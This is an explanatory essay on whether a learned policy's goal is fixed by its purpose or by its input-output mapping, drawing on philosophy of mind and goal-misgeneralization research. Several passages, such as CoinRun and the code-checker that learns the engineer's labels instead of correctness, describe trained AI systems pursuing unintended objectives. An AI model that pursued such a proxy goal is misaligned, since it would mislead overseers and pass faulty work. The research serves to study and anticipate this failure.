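# Should the Goals of Learned Policies Be Identified by Purpose or by Input-Output Mapping?

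## What do a purpose and an input-output mapping each say about a policy's goal?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. For example, a chess program's policy chooses a move for each board position, and a robot's policy turns camera images into motor commands. Engineers now seldom write these rules by hand. They train a neural network by adjusting its numerical settings, called parameters, until its behaviour scores well on some measure, and the policy is whatever rule the finished network follows. People who work with learned policies often say that they have goals, such as winning the game or reaching the charging station. This assumes some standard for whether two policies have the same goal. Two possible standards are to compare the outputs the policies give for each input and to compare the purpose of their behaviour.

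### Policies and training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as fixing a probability distribution over a system's decisions, given the information the system has when it decides, so a policy need not always give the same answer to the same input. Its running example is an artificial weather reporter, whose policy maps a weather report and a question to an answer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both classifiers and systems that act over time as functions from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. A classifier outputs labels, while a system that acts over time takes in states of the world or histories of observations and outputs actions.

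Training takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning, the designers choose a reward function, which scores each step the system takes with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward. In supervised learning, the designers supply examples that pair an input with a correct output, or label. For example, the inputs might be snippets of computer code, each labelled with an engineer's verdict on whether the code works. The most advanced current systems are typically trained in both ways. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages as pre-training on raw data, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

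Training selects a function by its score on the training data, but Shah and colleagues point out that two parameter settings can both score well on that data and still differ on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (roughly, the kinds of rule it learns most readily) and on accidents such as the random initial values of the parameters. So the reward function and the goal of the resulting policy need separate names. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the reward used in training the "intended objective" and the reward that the policy appears to optimise once its circumstances have changed the "behavioural objective".

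To individuate a goal is to say what makes it that goal and not another. The philosophy of mind has an older question of the same form. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, asks what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Functionalists answer that it is the role the state plays, whatever the creature is made of. Questions like these are about what makes two pains or two goals the same, which is a separate matter from how an observer could tell that they are.

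Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to language in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and its passive version differ in grammar but describe the same event, so a linguist may count two sentences or one meaning. Similarly, two people who both mean to run the Boston marathon may train on different days and eat different breakfasts. It would be odd to conclude from the breakfasts that their goals differ, though behaviour is still relevant to what their goals are.

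### Two senses of "function"

Both standards are called "function", which causes much confusion. In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input in a set called its domain. The rule "multiply by 2" is a function on the numbers. A probabilistic policy is also a function, since it assigns exactly one probability distribution to each input. The domain is part of the function's identity, so applying the same rule to fewer inputs gives a different function, called a restriction of the original. Two different functions can have identical restrictions, as "multiply by 2" and "square" do when the only inputs are 0 and 2.

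The other sense of the word concerns what a thing is for. Windscreen wipers are for clearing water, and *Function and Teleology* connects this with why they exist. The manufacturer put them on the car because they can clear water. Hearts pump blood and also make a beating sound, but the sound is a by-product, and only the pumping explains, through natural selection, why there are hearts.

One mechanism can have functions in both senses. *Functionalism 3*, teaching notes from Lancaster University, describes a hypothetical cluster of neurons that works out the size of a nose relative to the rest of a face. The cluster evaluates a mathematical function, since it applies a rule to data from the retina. Its job is to help its owner recognise people. The notes add that different materials and arrangements can do the same job, as when one car has aluminium pistons and another has steel ones.

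The two senses of "function" differ most in how they treat failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls functions in the biological sense normative, meaning that they set a standard which the thing may or may not meet. A diseased kidney still has the function of filtering blood. *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* argues similarly that any real component can malfunction, so always giving the correct sum can't be what makes a component an adder. In the mathematical sense, a device that returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 2 is perfectly computing a mapping other than addition. From here on, "purpose" refers to the normative sense and "input-output mapping" to the mathematical one.

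### A corridor and a coin

A small example shows where the standards diverge. An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It observes which cell it is in and which cell contains a coin. At each turn it can step left, step right or stay put, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The coin is in cell 5 throughout training.

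Training might produce a policy that always steps right, or one that steps towards the coin. In training, both step right on the input "agent in 3, coin in 5", then step right again on "agent in 4, coin in 5" and earn the reward. Both would also have stepped right from cell 1 or 2 if the agent had strayed there while exploring, so we couldn't tell the policies apart from any record of their choices in training.

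Then someone moves the coin to cell 1. The second policy goes left and reaches the coin in two steps, while the first walks to cell 5 and keeps stepping into the wall.

There are only twenty possible inputs, one for each way to put the agent and the coin in different cells. The two policies agree on the ten in which the coin lies to the agent's right and disagree on the other ten. With the coin in cell 5, only four of the twenty can occur, and the policies agree on all four. Moving the coin does not always expose the difference, since both policies collect it on their first step when it is in cell 4.

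Langosco and colleagues effectively ran a full-sized version of this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A program keeps generating new levels for the agent, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly instead, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

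A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that only picked among rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is weak evidence that it seeks the coin, because the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Three candidate answers

Do the two corridor policies have the same goal? There are at least three ways to decide.

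Two policies can be said to have the same goal in three senses: they give the same outputs on the inputs met in training, they give the same outputs on all possible inputs, or their behaviour serves the same purpose. In the second sense, a single difference in output is enough to make their goals different.

The second and third answers differ on another policy, which steps towards the coin with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. Its probability distribution differs from the steady coin-seeker's at all twenty inputs, including the training inputs. Yet it still reaches the coin wherever the coin lies, taking about 2.2 turns on average to travel two cells.

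| Policies compared | Same outputs in training | Same outputs everywhere | Same purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right; towards the coin | One goal | Two goals | Depends on what fixes a purpose |
| Towards the coin; towards the coin with pauses | Two goals | Two goals | One goal |

The entry reads "depends" because the third answer is incomplete without an account of where purposes come from. If the purpose of behaviour is whatever it reliably brings about as circumstances vary, then the policy that always steps right has a different purpose from the coin-seeker. If a purpose instead comes from history, as a heart's does, then perhaps both policies have the purpose of reaching the coin, because both earned their reward by reaching it. The policy that always steps right would then just be bad at reaching the coin once it has moved.

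Like the third answer, several formal treatments let a single goal cover many mappings. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a list of goals that a nearby person might have, such as a destination or a dish to cook. It pairs each goal with a "policy bank", a collection of ways someone with that goal might act, some of them probabilistic. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) sorts policies into classes by the experiences they lead to, and a goal determines which experiences count as equivalent. Abel and Ho discuss a simpler device, the set of acceptable policies, which only divides all deterministic policies into good and bad ones. None of these requires a purpose of the kind hearts have, but they show that a many-to-one relation between policies and goals is easy to write down. A single policy may also fit more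 than one goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°.

### What hangs on the choice

Crediting a policy with a goal is useful in practice mainly for predicting what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. The three answers support different predictions. If sharing a goal means only giving the same outputs in training, we can't tell from a shared goal whether two policies will behave differently when the coin moves. If it means giving the same outputs on all inputs, the prediction is perfect, but to establish that two policies share a goal we would already need to know the outputs we hoped to predict. We could check every input if there were twenty, but not for the agents that Brown and Young trained, which take in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. If it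 means sharing a purpose, we could predict where the agent will end up but not its route, and the prediction could still be wrong because an agent can fail at its purpose.

Whether goals help with forecasting is partly an empirical question. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The training had not determined these choices. A simple model gave each object one score per agent, with the scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The choices were thus orderly enough to predict, at least in what the researchers call a toy setting. The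 colours and shapes from the first stage still influenced choices after the second, so the choices did not depend only on the latest reward.

Goals also help distinguish one kind of failure from another. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot through the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, though standing still would usually have scored about zero. A forecaster who hypothesised that the agent's goal was to follow its partner could have predicted the second failure but not the first.

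The same difficulty arises when a system learns from labelled examples, with no movement or reward. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or how the engineer would label it. Both policies are perfect in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, and the training data fit two objectives that diverge widely elsewhere, the method may produce a system that pursues the wrong objective. If purpose identifies the goal, the two code-checkers have the same goal. If the input-output mapping identifies it, they have different goals, and an engineer who relied on the wrong code-checker would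 find out only after it had passed faulty code.

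## Why did some philosophers define mental states by what they are for?

The idea that a purpose can identify a goal comes from the dispute over what makes a state a pain. In *What Psychological States Are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) asked more generally when two organisms are in the same type of psychological state. Wanting something is one such state, so an answer would also settle when two organisms want the same thing.

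### Behaviourism

Logical behaviourism, which Gilbert Ryle and others defended in the mid-twentieth century, is close to the view that an input-output mapping identifies a goal. Its supporters held that a statement about a mental state means the same as a statement about how someone is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of "Amelia is thirsty", which would mean roughly "if someone offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". The view was attractive because behaviour is public. Anyone can see whether Amelia drinks, so it is easy to explain how people learn the word "thirsty" or apply it to each other.

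However, what a mental state makes someone do depends on their other mental states. A person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows what it is and doesn't care more about losing weight. Behaviourists covered such cases with the phrase "other things being equal", but as Block points out, they could spell that phrase out only by mentioning more mental states, which they were trying to define. Similarly, someone who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. In the corridor from the previous section, an agent that wanted the coin but wrongly believed it lay to the left would walk left.

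In 1963, Hilary Putnam added an objection based on two imaginary communities. People in the first feel pain but have none of the dispositions that behaviourists associate with it, while people in the second have all the dispositions but feel no pain. A committed behaviourist could deny that such people are possible. The argument about ice cream is harder to resist because it requires only ordinary people who have several mental states at once.

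### Machine tables

Putnam instead included internal states in the definition. In papers from 1960 and 1967, he compared the mind to a machine governed by a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O." For minds he preferred a probabilistic version, in which the table gives the chance of each next state and output.

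Block illustrates this with a two-state machine. Its only possible input is 1, and its output indicates whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s.

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |

If the machine starts in S1 and receives three 1s, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd" and finishes in S2. Since the same input produces different outputs, the output is not a function of the current input alone. The table gives both the output and the next state as functions of the current state and input.

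According to Block, S1 is nothing more than its place in the table. Being in S1 means being in the first of two states, where receiving a 1 in the first produces "Odd" and a move to the second, and receiving a 1 in the second produces "Even" and a move back. Gears or transistors could do this. Functionalists think of pain in the same way.

The same approach can be tried on desires. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) describes a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and has two states, S1 and S2. In S1, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine to S2, where a second nickel buys one. As a crude picture, we might call S1 wanting a dime and S2 wanting a nickel. No functionalist thinks this machine wants anything, but functionalists claim that something with a vastly larger table of such rules would.

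A defender of input-output mappings could correctly reply that the odd/even machine's outputs depend only on its inputs, if we count every input since it started. But functionalism also requires a machine to have the right internal states. Imagine another machine that cycles through four states, uttering "Odd", "Even", "Odd", "Even". It has the same mapping as Block's machine because it gives the same answers to every sequence of 1s. But a machine with only two states cannot realise a table with four distinct states. The four-state machine can realise Block's table, since its states can be grouped into two pairs. A machine that looked up all its answers in an enormous list would be a more extreme example of different internal workings producing the same outputs.

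There are three positions on what two systems must share to be in the same mental state: an input-output mapping, a causal role for their internal states, or a purpose. Putnam's functionalism takes the second position, though its name suggests an input-output mapping or a purpose.

### Defining all the states at once

A machine table puts the whole system in one state at a time, but a person can want lunch, fear a dog and believe it is Tuesday all at once. Most later functionalists therefore used a method that David Lewis published in 1972, which he adapted from a technique of the logician Frank Ramsey.

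The method starts from a theory that names mental states. Block uses a deliberately silly one: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Next, we replace each mental word with a variable, keep the words for inputs and outputs, and state that something fits the pattern. Writing ∃ for "there is", this gives

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁; x₁ causes "Ouch" and x₂; x₂ causes a wrinkled brow).

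This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. A definition of pain needs one more clause:

y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁; x₁ causes "Ouch" and x₂; x₂ causes a wrinkled brow; and y has x₁).

Worry has the same definition with "y has x₂" at the end. Pain and worry help to define each other, but the definitions aren't circular because neither word appears in them. Lewis defined mental states together as a set, constrained only by the set's inputs and outputs, whereas the behaviourists had tried to define them one by one.

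A serious theory would have to be much longer, which makes it harder to say when two people share a mental state. Suppose you say "damn" when you stub your toe and I say "darn". Block argues that if this difference can ever matter mentally, the theory has to mention it, and then our pains have different roles. So do our desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires, until we have almost no mental states in common. Lewis answered that a creature need only come close to fitting the theory. That is sensible, but it has proved hard to say how close. Without a standard for how close is close enough, causal roles would separate goals about as finely as input-output mappings do.

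Differences between bodies cause a similar problem. Block considers the desire to get a ball to the end of a field. We might define it partly as a tendency to kick the ball if one has legs, to push it if one has some other kind of limb, and so on, but nobody could finish the list. The list would also have to cover how the limbs are wired up, since with the wrong wiring the same desire might leave the ball stuck in one's mouth. We could instead define inputs and outputs by their roles too, but Block replies that the resulting structure would be so abstract that the economy of Bolivia might fit it if a wealthy eccentric manipulated the economy.

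### The nation of China

Bolivia is an example of what Block calls liberalism, the fault of crediting things with minds they don't have. His best-known example starts with a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights in the head show which sensory neurons are active, and buttons work the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Each of the others handles a different entry in the machine table that describes you.

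Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion at the time, each with a two-way radio connected to the artificial body. Satellites display the system's current state. For an hour, the system has the same machine table as you. Functionalism implies that it also has your mental states, including any headache you have, and Block thinks this implication is absurd.

Functionalists can exclude some unwanted cases without bringing in purposes. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits, and shouts it again. We could pair the water's condition at each shout with S1 and S2, and the heat it exchanges with "Odd" and "Even". Block agrees that the bucket isn't an odd/even machine, because a genuine realisation must also satisfy conditionals about inputs that never arrived. But this requirement doesn't exclude the China system, because during its hour it would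 have responded as you would to any input the body might have received.

Putnam had proposed another restriction, that nothing can feel pain if it is made of parts that have the same sort of organisation. He wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer. Block answers by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons. The ships imitate our kind of matter so well that a visitor could eat and breathe them. After a few years her body would consist mostly of spaceships, and it is hard to believe she would have stopped feeling anything.

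The China case rests on an intuition, and brains also seem unlikely to have feelings. Block replies that we know brains can have them because we have brains and we feel. But his doubt is mainly about feeling. It is less obvious that a billion people with radios couldn't together form a system that wants something, and wanting matters more than pain for the question of goals.

### Roles with a purpose

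Elliott Sober and William Lycan proposed that functionalists had gone wrong by thinking of functions in terms of machine tables and forgetting what biologists mean by "function". Sober argued in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind* (1985) that the standard criticisms of functionalism lose their force once "function" has its teleological sense. On this view, a state is a pain only if it is for playing the role of pain. A state of an army or an economy would therefore not be a pain even if it played that role, because it is for something else or for nothing.

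Lycan developed the view in his book *Consciousness* (1987). According to *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009), Lycan took the function of a psychological capacity to be a purpose established by natural selection. He then broke each capacity down into simpler workers with purposes of their own. For example, an invented face recogniser contains a "viewpoint locator", an "analyser" that encodes the features, a "librarian" that looks for a match in memory and a "public relations officer" that gets the name spoken. The analyser contains a scanner, the scanner contains a light meter, and the light meter contains light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan thinks purpose comes in degrees, and the chemicals have very little of it. Because he describes the mind as a team of little workers himself, he can't object to Block's little men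 simply for being little men, and his objection has to concern what their work is for.

Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* gives a more general reason to look beyond causes, which is that everything has causal relations. An opaque object takes in light of all wavelengths and gives out some of them, plus heat, so it too has inputs, outputs and states in between. In an engine, only some causal facts are relevant. A camshaft has many effects, but its capacity to lift the valves is what helps explain how the engine produces power. In a blog post, *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, Piccinini reports that Lycan later said he denied the name "functionalism" to purely causal versions because they don't specify which causal relations count.

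Eric Thomson, a commenter on that post, was not persuaded. He argued that biologists find out what an enzyme does by studying its part in the cell, without needing evolutionary history, and that once they have chosen what to explain, the relevant causes are not arbitrary. This seems right about selecting causes, but it helps less with failure, because an enzyme that has stopped working no longer plays that part.

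### Damage and disease

A separate argument for defining mental states by their purposes is that they can fail to serve them. Suppose an animal has a state that normally makes it look for water and drink. After a brain injury, the state makes it pace up and down beside a stream instead. We might well say that the animal still wants water and that the injury stops the desire from serving its purpose. But a theory that identifies the desire by its actual effects implies that the animal no longer has it, because those effects have changed.

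A sceptic could accept that result and say that the injury destroyed the desire. The argument is more convincing for parts of the mind whose function is clearer. Robert Koons and Alexander Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, give the example of a visual subsystem that processes shapes. Illness can leave it rarely or never doing what it should, yet it remains a subsystem for processing shapes. A psychological theory can't list the effects of every possible injury, since there is no limit to how complicated injuries can be, so it has to describe how mental states are normally connected.

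"Normally" then needs an explanation. Koons and Pruss conclude that the normal connections are the ones that are supposed to hold. "Normally" can't mean "usually", because a badly damaged subsystem usually fails. It also can't easily mean "usually, in systems of this kind", because the theory was meant to determine what kind of system this is, and a mind might be the only one of its kind. Koons and Pruss add that how often a system does something depends on its surroundings, so we would also need to know which surroundings are normal.

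Block's own example illustrates the point, probably by accident. Before the machine described above, he presents a version that also accepts 0s. It utters "Odd" in S1 and "Even" in S2 whatever it receives, and it changes state only on a 1. Block notes that if the first input is a 0, the machine wrongly reports an odd number of 1s. He adds that its answers are correct once it has received a 1, but it is wrong at every 0. For example, after a 1 and then a 0 it utters "Even", though it has received only one 1. These answers are mistakes because the machine is for reporting whether the number of 1s is odd, not because of anything in its table.

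Koons and Pruss also argue that no set of conditionals can define a mind, even an undamaged one. Read as a material conditional, "if it receives I, it produces O" is true whenever the input never arrives. The moon would then have a human mind, since it never receives the inputs. Functionalists therefore use conditionals about what would happen. Now suppose a woman has a bomb strapped to her that would explode if she were in a certain mental state and received a certain input, but this never happens. The conditional about how she would respond is false, because she would be dead, yet she plainly has a mind. Adding "with no outside interference" doesn't help, since a fatal disease could replace the bomb.

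They argue that adding "provided that she survives" would not help, using an idea from Harry Frankfurt, who applied it in a debate about free will. A manipulator has a script for someone's thoughts and will force her back to it if she deviates. She happens to follow the script unaided, so the manipulator does nothing. All her thoughts are her own, but the usual conditionals are false, because she would have ended up in the scripted state whatever state she had been in before.

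These examples count equally against the view that a goal is a mapping over all possible inputs, because such a mapping is a large set of conditionals. Suppose a fault would make the coin-seeking agent freeze in one of its twenty possible situations, and that situation never comes up. Its mapping differs from that of a coin-seeker without the fault, but it would be strange to say the two have different goals.

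### Does purpose exclude Block's cases?

The appeal to purpose handles accidental cases well, since nobody put the water in the bucket to count shouts and an opaque object isn't for anything. But it may not exclude the nation of China, the case for which Sober and Lycan needed it. In Block's story, officials agree to realise a human mind, and every citizen gets a radio designed for the job. If a maker's intentions can give a windscreen wiper its purpose, they can presumably also give the system's states the purpose of playing the roles they play.

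One answer is that these states have the wrong purpose. Human pain is for protecting the body, whereas the Chinese version is for imitating human pain, and Block describes such systems as "designed to mimic us". But if the officials grew fond of the artificial body and kept the system running so that it would avoid fire and sharp objects, the state would then be for protecting a body. Anyone who doubted that the system could feel pain would probably still doubt it.

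The other answer is to accept only purposes that come from natural selection, as Lycan's account does for psychological capacities. That excludes China, but it also excludes any robot, however capable, whose purposes all come from its designers. Block objects that it would even exclude you, if your grandparents turned out to have formed by chance from particles in a swamp. Designers' intentions can't be the source of purpose for all minds either, because, as Koons and Pruss point out, designers have minds too and would need earlier designers, and so on without end. They propose instead that purposes belong to the natures of things, as Aristotle thought, though they admit that most naturalists would not regard this as naturalism. For deliberately arranged systems like China, then, appealing to purpose mostly moves the dispute from whether the system has the right causal roles to where purposes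 come from.

The two arguments for purpose support slightly different views. Sober and Lycan exclude Block's cases by requiring a state both to play the causal role and to have that role as its purpose. Allowing for damage means dropping the first requirement, so that a state can have the purpose without playing the role. The natural compromise is to treat only the purpose as essential, but if a state didn't have to play the role at all, one that had never caused anything could be a desire for water as long as it was supposed to cause drinking.

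Sober had reservations of his own. He named his article after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who saw a perfectly performed function in everything, and he counts the idea that psychological functions distinguish one psychological state from another among the Panglossian assumptions he hopes psychology will outgrow. One possible worry is that different states can seem to share a purpose. Fear and disgust, for example, may both be for keeping an animal away from harm. Anyone who tells mental states apart by purpose has to describe the purposes finely enough to separate them, for instance as avoiding predators and avoiding infection.

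## Is it a problem that a purpose allows many outputs for one input?

Once we know a system's state and input, Putnam's machine tables leave very little open about what it will do next. We can predict much less from its purpose alone. If we know only that a robot is trying to reach a charging station, we can't say whether it will turn left or right at the next junction, since either turn might get it there.

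A purpose allows many outputs for one input, which looks like a problem for anyone who wants to identify goals by purpose. Functionalists want to identify a state by what it does. A mathematical function seems suited to that because it determines the output, or the probability of each output, for every input, and a purpose doesn't. The objection is that a purpose therefore can't identify states in the way functionalism requires, and only seems able to because "function" can mean either a purpose or a mapping.

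### Sixteen policies for one corner

An agent on a three-by-three grid starts in the top-left cell and can move one cell up, down, left or right. Its goal is to reach the bottom-right cell in as few moves as possible. It has to go right twice and down twice, in any order, so there are 6 shortest paths. The table shows which moves from each cell keep the agent on a shortest path.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
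|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Right or down | Right or down | Down |
| Row 2 | Right or down | Right or down | Down |
| Row 3 | Right | Right | Goal |

A deterministic policy assigns one move to every cell, including cells the agent may never enter. Four cells have two equally good moves, and the other four have only one, so 2⁴ = 16 different policies get the agent to the corner as fast as possible from anywhere on the grid.

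If a goal is an input-output mapping, these sixteen policies have sixteen different goals. Some of the differences would never show up in an agent that always started in the top-left cell. For example, four of the policies take it right twice and then down twice, and differ only in what they do in the centre cell and the cell to its left, which aren't on that route. If policies can be probabilistic, there are infinitely many goals, because a policy can go right with any probability in each of the four cells and serve the purpose equally well. A policy that goes right from the top-left cell with probability 0.5 would have a different goal from one that does so with probability 0.51.

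The purpose still rules out most policies. If we count only moves that stay on the grid, there are 2,592 deterministic policies, and only 16 of them take a shortest path from every cell. If the agent only has to reach the corner eventually, 192 qualify. So a purpose can allow more than one move in some cells and still determine exactly which policies serve it.

### What individuation requires

A purpose doesn't determine a single output for each input, as the objection says, but it doesn't have to. Identifying goals requires a rule for when two policies have the same goal, and that rule can allow many outputs for one input. In the same way, sorting people by birthday puts everyone in exactly one group, even though many people share each birthday.

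On the grid, we could say that two policies have the same goal if they bring the agent to rest in the same cell wherever it starts. A policy that always ends in the bottom-right cell can't also always end in the top-right one, so no policy falls into both groups. There is a mapping here, but it runs from policies to goals. Functionalists need at most one goal for each policy, not one move for each cell. (Whether a policy's behaviour really does settle on one goal is a separate difficulty.)

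*Goals and the Structure of Experience* contains a more general version of this idea. An "experience" is a sequence of actions and observations. In a given environment, a policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of these distributions that allows ties. A set of tied distributions is a "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, meaning end. Two policies π and π′ are equivalent for a goal when the goal ranks the distributions they produce, P(π) and P(π′), equally.

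Their example is a walk to a park by any of six routes. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, those that pass the café and those that don't. The six paths across the grid would split in the same way if the agent also had to visit the centre cell, since four go through it and two go round the edge.

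This answers the objection, but it doesn't explain what it means for two policies to share a goal. Someone who stays at home and someone who walks to the station both fail to reach the park, so their policies may also tie in the ranking. We would hardly conclude that both people were trying to get to the park. The framework starts with the ranking, which we can use to determine which policies serve a given goal equally well. We need something more to determine which goal a policy has.

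The grouping also depends on the environment, which Amir and colleagues assume the agent models as fixed. Suppose someone puts a block the agent can't see in the centre of the grid. Starting from the top-left cell, eight of the sixteen policies still reach the corner because they go round the edge. The other eight walk into the block and stay there. Policies that were equivalent on the open grid no longer are, so a definition of equivalence has to specify which environments count.

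### Attempts to restore the mapping

A defender of mappings might try to recover a single output by adding more to the input. For example, an agent might go right from the top-left cell on its first visit and down on its second. Its move depends on both the cell and its memory, as with Block's odd/even machine. For any deterministic agent, a full enough description of its state gives a function from cell and state to move.

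That works for one agent at a time, but it doesn't remove the differences between the sixteen policies. Each policy already gives exactly one move for every cell. Where one moves right and another moves down, adding information about their internal states would not make their outputs the same.

Agents with memories are even harder to describe with a single mapping, because they may have different kinds of internal state. One might count its visits while another consults a stored map, and a function defined on the first agent's states isn't defined on the second's. We could say that each agent moves closer to the corner whatever state it is in, but that again describes what the behaviour achieves.

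A better way to get a mapping out of a purpose is to let each output be a set of moves. The table above is a mathematical function, since it assigns exactly one set to each cell, such as {right, down} or {down}. All sixteen policies choose their moves from those sets, so they all satisfy a single function for the goal of taking the shortest route.

This doesn't work for every goal. Suppose the agent only has to reach the corner eventually. Moving left from the top-middle cell is fine if the policy then goes down from the top-left cell and on to the corner. But if the policy goes right from the top-left cell, the agent will move back and forth between the two cells forever. Whether a move is acceptable depends on the policy's other moves, so we have to judge the policy as a whole by where it takes the agent.

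### One end by various means

The idea that behaviour can keep the same end while its movements vary is much older than learned policies. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that it applies to machines as well as animals. When we lift a glass of water to drink, they wrote, we choose "a specific purpose, not a specific movement"; we don't tell particular muscles to contract in a particular order.

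Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. They thought that all purposeful behaviour could be said to need negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's errors. If the correction overshoots, the system may swing more and more widely and miss the goal. They compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, and whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouth.

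Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ended "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" by contrasting causality, which they said implies a functional relationship, with teleology, which they said is concerned with behaviour and not with functional relationships. So they accepted the objection's premise that a purpose isn't a mapping, but didn't see it as a reason to give up purposes. They also studied behaviour by relating a thing's outputs to its inputs, without looking at its internal structure. On their approach, someone who knew the whole mapping and the environment would therefore have all the evidence about the thing's purpose, even though the purpose was not the mapping itself.

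In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to say more exactly what varied means to a goal have in common. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, explains their two main conditions. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Both conditions come in degrees. All sixteen policies on the grid show some plasticity, because they reach the corner from any other cell. They can also cope with a push into another cell, since it only gives them a new starting point, but they cannot compensate for a block in the way.

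Nagel's favourite biological example was the system that keeps water at about 90% of a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. Different combinations of these responses restore the same concentration after different disturbances.

A marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side and after a moderate push. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau replies with a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, but nobody thinks the pendulum has a goal. If we require two independent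 restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet still qualifies. If we also require those forces to be coordinated, we exclude the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water.

Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. Tugby considers a less drastic response. Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed degrees of goal-directedness, so perhaps the marble is directed to the bottom of the bowl, but much less so than a homing missile is to its target. Either way, the marble example raises a question about which things have goals, but it doesn't show that things with the same goal must move the same way.

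A more relevant difficulty is that the outcome a system keeps constant may not be what its behaviour is for. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the day. Wright thought experiments with artificial light could show that their goal is a constant level of light. He thought the function of the behaviour was to maintain a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight, though Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. If we move a lamp, the plankton will follow the light even if this no longer protects them. An account based on robust outcomes would therefore give their swimming a different purpose from one based on past benefits, but both would allow many swimming movements to serve that purpose.

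### When there is nothing to reach

Israel Scheffler raised a harder problem in 1959. People and animals often look for things that aren't there. Okasha gives the example of a salmon that returns to its natal stream after the stream has dried up. The definition from Rosenblueth and colleagues requires the salmon to be directed towards some relation with another object, but the stream no longer exists, so it can't be that object or send signals to correct the salmon's course. Appealing to plasticity runs into the same problem, because there are no alternative paths to a place that isn't there.

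The problem affects any attempt to group policies by the outcomes they actually produce. An agent that searches for coins and an agent that searches for keys, placed in identical corridors with no coins or keys, might walk up and down in exactly the same way and find nothing. Sorting them by outcome would group them together, even though they search for different things.

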